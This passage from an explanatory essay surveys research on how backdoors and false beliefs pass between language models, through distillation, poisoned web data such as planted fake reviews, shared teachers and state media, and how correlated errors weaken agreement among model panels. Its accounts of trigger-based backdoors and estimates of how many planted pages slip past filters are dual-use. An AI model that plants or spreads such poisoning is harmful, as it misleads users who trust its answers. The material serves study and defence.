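Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues compared the two methods directly in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then distilled them into students of the same or smaller size. The students trained on 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of the backdoor.

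The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests containing the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% on average, slightly less than the original models' 2.2%, so the backdoor did not pass to these students. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5%. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a Gemma student trained on ordinary questions, with a trigger made of words common in those questions.

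Mansurov and colleagues explain that a backdoor changes the teacher's text only when the trigger is present, so text without the trigger gives the student almost no evidence of the backdoor. The backdoor may also have failed to transfer through number sequences because the team fully fine-tuned the students. Nief and Blank and their colleagues saw no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning.

The same study includes an experiment that comes close to testing whether students inherit facts. The researchers trained teachers on difficult science questions from GPQA, including ones they later used to test the students. Students trained only on these teachers' number sequences scored 3.2 percentage points higher on average than before. But some of this gain came from the extra training itself. In a control with the smallest Qwen model, training on numbers from a teacher that had never seen the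 questions raised the student's score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points when the teacher had been trained on them. The difference is three answers on a 198-question test.

The difference was larger, at 5.1 points or ten answers, when the teacher wrote ordinary text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, students trained on number sequences from the two teachers scored 8.9 points apart. One of the teachers had trained on separate practice questions, so its students must have gained some general skill at such tests rather than the answers to particular questions. Most of these results come from a single training run, and none of them shows that a student learned a specific fact, true or false.

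### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

A student that shows its teacher's backdoor may not have got it from the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families a backdoor that made them refuse when a prompt contained the rare string "tq". They distilled each teacher into a smaller model of the same family, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. Each student learned from both its teacher's text and its teacher's probabilities.

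The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 others. To check that a student was reacting to the trigger and not just to any odd string, they subtracted its average refusal rate for six similar strings from its rate for "tq" and called the result selectivity. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the student refused every time for "tq" and never for the other strings. The table gives the results for triggers at the end of the prompt.

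| Student | Text and probabilities from the teacher | No teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. Only the Qwen student needed one, and most of the help came from the teacher's text, since the student's selectivity was still 0.40 without the teacher's probabilities. The 150 refusals were the same with or without a teacher, so the difference came from the teacher's 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit another model's style more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. If so, a teacher's harmless answers could help a student learn a false claim from elsewhere in its data.

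When none of the training prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was almost exactly zero in all three families. This seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' finding that even rare triggers partly transferred through probabilities. Differences in scoring may explain much of the disagreement. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal the teacher had learned, whereas Mansurov and colleagues had a language model recognise refusals in any wording. When Mansurov and colleagues looked for the exact sentence, they found it in none of their students' answers.

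Studies of planted beliefs need a similar control. A student that favours Brand A after distillation could have learned this from its teacher or from the fake reviews in its own pretraining data.

### Whether a false fact could pass unseen

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have shown a specific false fact passing to a student through text that never states it. The published experiments cover favourite animals, feelings about public figures and countries, attitudes to harm, test performance and backdoors.

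Like a backdoor, the printer belief affects the teacher's answers only when a particular subject comes up. Mansurov and colleagues' reasoning implies that text about other subjects should carry little trace of it. The teachers in these experiments were also strongly biased, often because they had been instructed to love the target. If planted pages made a belief only slightly more likely, the signal would be weaker.

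However, Blank and colleagues showed that students can copy shifts in a teacher's internal state, and the traces of single-subject training described earlier are shifts of this kind. A teacher trained on thousands of documents about one false fact might therefore pass that belief to a student, but a belief learned from mixed pretraining data would probably leave a much fainter trace.

Logit distillation is a more plausible way for the student to inherit the leaning. If the student's prompts include even a few questions about printers, the loss trains it to match the teacher's probability for "Brand A", regardless of which answer the teacher writes. A developer could remove every false statement from the text and still pass on the leaning through the teacher's probabilities at the positions where it chose the true answer.

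Researchers could test this with false facts like those implanted by Slocum and colleagues. They would train one teacher model on a false claim and a matched control on the true version. Both teachers would answer the same prompts, and the researchers would discard any answer that touched on the subject. They would then train students on the remaining data, comparing students from the teachers' model family with students from another, LoRA with full fine-tuning, and training on text alone with training on the teachers' output probabilities. If the two teachers' students consistently assigned different probabilities to the false answer, the difference would have come from data that never stated it.

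## When separately built models share the same false belief

Suppose an assistant tells a shopper that Brand A's printers break down less often than other brands'. The shopper doubts this and asks four assistants from other companies, which all give the same answer. How much this agreement should reassure the shopper depends on whether the other four models could have learned the claim from the same source as the first.

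### How models come to share a belief

All five models may have trained on the same fake reviews. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, writes that developers use Common Crawl so often that it has arguably become a foundation of language models.

Two models could both learn the printer claim even if their developers kept mostly different planted pages. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who tries 186,000 pages gets about 250 planted comments past one developer's filters. Another developer, whose filters are just as strict but reject different pages, would also end up with about 250. If the two sets of filters were unrelated, someone comparing the datasets would find only about 14 planted pages in both.

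If the false belief came from the web, the models that share it will be those trained on data collected after the fake reviews appeared, whichever company built them. A model trained on older data should not hold the belief. The models that share it may still differ on other subjects.

Models can also share a belief because they trained on the same teacher's outputs. The belief should then appear in the teacher's students, even those whose own web data is older than the reviews. It should mostly be limited to subjects the teacher wrote about, since no one has demonstrated that a specific fact can pass to a student through text on unrelated subjects.

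Models are most closely related when they share a base model. Two assistants built on the same pretrained model start with all of its beliefs, so they should make the same mistakes on hundreds of unrelated subjects, except those covered in post-training. Mistakes on other subjects are therefore a rough guide to why models share a false belief. If five models share a false belief about printers but otherwise make different mistakes, they were probably trained on the same web pages. If they also make the same mistakes about chemistry, law and geography, they are more likely to be related.

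### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of five models answers 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three models err on the same question, which has a probability of

$$10\,(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5\,(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9%. If one common source decides the answer for all five, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the other four models add nothing.

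Real panels fall between these extremes. When *n* errors have the same variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent models gives the effective number of models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent models is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which is about 1.7 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of model judges whose errors are equally correlated.

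*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes clear that the formula describes averages. It therefore doesn't directly give the error rate of a majority vote. That rate depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose a common source determines all five models' answers on 60% of questions, and the models err independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.6, and the majority is wrong on 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.86%, or about 6.3%, of questions.

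Unanimous answers lose even more of their value. If each model is wrong once in 10 times, five independent models that all agree on a question with two possible answers are wrong about once in 59,000 times. In the example with the common source, they are wrong about once in 14, so their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one model's answer.

Even this calculation overstates the panel's reliability when someone has planted the belief, because the correlation is an average over many questions, most of which no attacker has targeted. Five models could have nearly independent errors on a benchmark and still all favour Brand A.

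### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

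On the larger leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. But accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different base architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. A simple measure of similarity therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

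$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the two models match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

They also showed that a model grading other models can overrate answers that share its mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, judging free-form answers from its own knowledge, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, scoring 51% against 41%. A judge that believes the printer claim would likewise mark "Brand A" as correct.

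More recent studies have measured shared errors across whole panels of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

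The nine-model panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli's simulation predicted about 94% for a panel whose models had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People often disagree about the sentences in this dataset, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

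Models also tend to share wrong answers to questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

The highest correlations don't necessarily reflect shared false beliefs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the formula, the three models would count as about 1.2 independent models. But the study measured each error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If two good forecasters independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't occur, both have an error of 0.7.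 Surprising events therefore produce correlated errors even in forecasters who share no mistaken belief.

### Agreement without a common source

These studies focus on errors because models can agree simply by being right. But models can also share an error for reasons other than a shared false belief, such as a mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 chose the same option on each of six others. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

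Difficulty is a more general explanation. Two students who have never met will both fail the hard questions in an exam, and a tempting wrong option will attract both of them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues with this in mind. They gave each model *j* an ability θ<sub>*j*</sub>, and each answer option *i* a difficulty *d<sub>i</sub>* and a weight *a<sub>i</sub>* for how strongly ability matters:

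$$P(\text{model } j \text{ judges option } i \text{ correctly}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Φ converts the total into a probability. These probabilities accounted for most of the excess agreement between models, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

The result is inconclusive because the method infers each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the method found almost no excess agreement because it had classified the questions that all those models failed as hard. The excess reappeared when they added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

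This method would miss a planted belief. If every model on a leaderboard had learned from the same fake reviews that Brand A is more reliable, the printer question would look very hard. Detecting the common source requires either a model trained without the planted text or a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators, which accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer division of the items. This suggests that models share mistakes that people don't find especially hard to avoid. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

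Similar post-training might account for some of the rest. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in instruction-tuned models. If companies train their assistants to be helpful and cautious in similar ways, the assistants may give the same cautious wrong answer without sharing a false belief. But developers also often train on another model's text during instruction tuning, so a common teacher could explain this finding equally well.

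### Records and tests of descent

Public information about which models were trained on the outputs of others is incomplete. Some developers report it. For example, Ettinger and colleagues disclosed that OLMo 2 Instruct generated exercises for Olmo 3. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, notes that DeepSeek distilled reasoning from its R1 model into a chat model built on its V3 base. Developers of proprietary models often keep even the base architecture secret.

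One pair of models on Kim and colleagues' smaller leaderboard suggests that the public record of how models are related may omit a lot. Of the roughly 3,100 questions that both Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 got wrong, they chose different wrong answers on only about four, a 99.87% match. Two Llama models with a documented relationship agreed on 97% of their shared errors, but Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between text-unicorn and Palmyra. Shared web text alone seems unlikely to produce so close a match, though an error in the leaderboard's data could.

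Separately built models can also share a teacher through a public dataset. GPT-4 wrote the ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of scored responses. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.71 between 13 model judges on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.49 on two datasets rated by people. The paper suggests that judges trained on similar scoring rules come to give similar scores. But without a comparison between judges that were and were not trained on GPT-4's ratings, the difference could just as well come from the responses in the dataset.

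Statistical tests can sometimes establish that one model descends from another when no record shows it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that require both models' weights. The units inside a network layer have no natural order, so similar units in two separately trained models would occupy the same positions only by chance. A fine-tuned copy mostly keeps its parent's arrangement. The tests compare the weights, or the units' responses to random text, layer by layer and combine the results into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent. The researchers checked the tests on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and publicly known descent.

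*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model descends from another when the suspected descendant's weights are secret. It relies on models' tendency to memorise recent training examples better than older ones. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model should not show better memorisation of the late examples than of the early ones. A model that does probably descends from the developer's. A related test checks whether a piece of text came from the developer's model, which could help to identify an undeclared teacher. These tests need the original training data, along with either a great deal of text from the suspected descendant or the training of further models.

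The p-values let an investigator limit one of the two error rates, the rate of false alarms. If the investigator calls two models related whenever the p-value is below 1%, at most 1% of independent pairs will produce a false alarm. Five models form ten pairs, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the panel could be as high as about 10%. The p-values don't limit the other error rate, the share of related pairs that a test misses, which depends on how much the descendant has changed and how much text the investigator can obtain.

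A pair of models can pass these tests and still share the printer belief, because both tests treat two models as independent if neither descends from the other or from a common ancestor. If two companies start from separate random weights but train on the same fake reviews, their models count as independent even though both got the belief from the same reviews.

### A nonsense phrase and an invented disease

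One of the clearest examples of the same error in different companies' models arose by accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that appears in about two dozen scientific papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist spotted it in 2022, and that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov traced it to a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" was in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, and a faulty scan could have joined them.

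*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes mistranslation from Farsi as another apparent source of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and papers from Iran used the English phrase in 2017 and 2019, too early for GPT-3 to have supplied it.

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, from different companies, also produced it. The researchers compared public information about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* also covers the case.

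The error appears in models from different companies but not in older models, as we would expect if the newer models learned it from a common web source. The models were completing text, which also suggests that the error came from training rather than live search. But completing a snippet is weak evidence of belief, because a model can reproduce mistakes from a passage it has memorised, and Snoswell and colleagues didn't ask the models whether the technique exists. The models may also have had a common teacher, since text written by OpenAI's models was already widespread on the web when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5.

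The invented disease bixonimania is the reverse case, a deliberate falsehood that probably reached chatbots through search. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team began publishing material about it in early 2024, posting two blog articles and two preprints. The preprints thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini was saying that blue light caused it. ChatGPT also discussed it as a possible diagnosis.

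One planted claim appeared in three companies' products, but the chatbots may have found the preprints through web search when someone asked, rather than learned the claim in training. A few months is very little time for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result, and Copilot is part of a search engine. To tell which happened, a tester would have to ask again with web search turned off, or use a model whose training data ended before 2024. Removing the pages would remove the falsehood from later answers if it came from search, but not if it was in the model's weights.

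### State media in the training data

Government-controlled news provides a larger test of how shared web text affects separately built models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese state-coordinated articles with CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

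To test whether commercial models had trained on this material, researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. This is evidence that the models learned the phrases in training, because a model cannot easily guess ten exact words.

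To test the effect of such text, they continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on it and then gave the model standard post-training in English. After the model had trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the weakest.

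Commercial models showed a matching slant. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75% of pairs. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. With another model as the rater, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 84% of pairs for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models also tended to favour the government more when answering in the country's own language.

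This is probably the best evidence that models from separate companies have learned the same slant from the same kind of source. It doesn't completely isolate the source, since Chinese text that officials didn't script may also be more favourable to the government, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own. The models also share a favourable slant more than a specific false fact. Officials wrote the articles to persuade people, but Waight and colleagues believe the influence on language models has so far been unintentional.

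The language effect suggests a way to check a model's answer. If a Chinese speaker asks GPT-4o and Claude the same question in Chinese, the models may agree because both learned from the same articles. Asking one of them again in English could reveal more than comparing their Chinese answers. This check would fail for the printer claim if the fake reviews were in every language the shopper could use.

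A shared slant is likely to be strongest in languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a pair of open pretraining datasets, for articles from state-run and public media. These outlets supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. Among the English pages from these outlets, the share from those under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose sharply after mid-2024, mainly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. Developers who respect these blocks will lose the same independent sources.

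Li and colleagues also gave models state media articles as retrieved documents, and the models' answers about territorial disputes moved towards the publishing country's claims. This effect comes from search and would end when the documents were removed.

At least one campaign seems to target the models themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data. TildeOpen's developers responded by excluding known propaganda domains and filtering Russian text by topic. Excluding domains has limits, however, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web.

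It is less clear that such campaigns have changed what models store in their weights. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, though AI summaries above search results did worse. The test, by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, covered finished products, many of which can search the web. A chatbot that finds a fact-check online may give the right answer even if it learned the false story in training.

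### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that planted one false claim in public web text and then found it in the memory of several models trained separately by different developers. Two studies make it plausible that the same text would mislead separate models. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models from more than one developer on false capitals, and Zhang and colleagues planted the same claims in models of five sizes. But in both studies the researchers chose how much false text to use and put it directly into the training data, so every model was certain to receive it.

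A realistic test would start from one web archive containing planted comments. Several teams would pretrain models on it from different random weights, each using its own filtering and post-training. They would also train matched controls without the planted comments, to measure how much of the models' agreement on the false claim came from those comments. The teams could then compare that agreement with the models' overall error correlation, to see whether models that seem diverse on ordinary questions still give the same false answer to the planted one.
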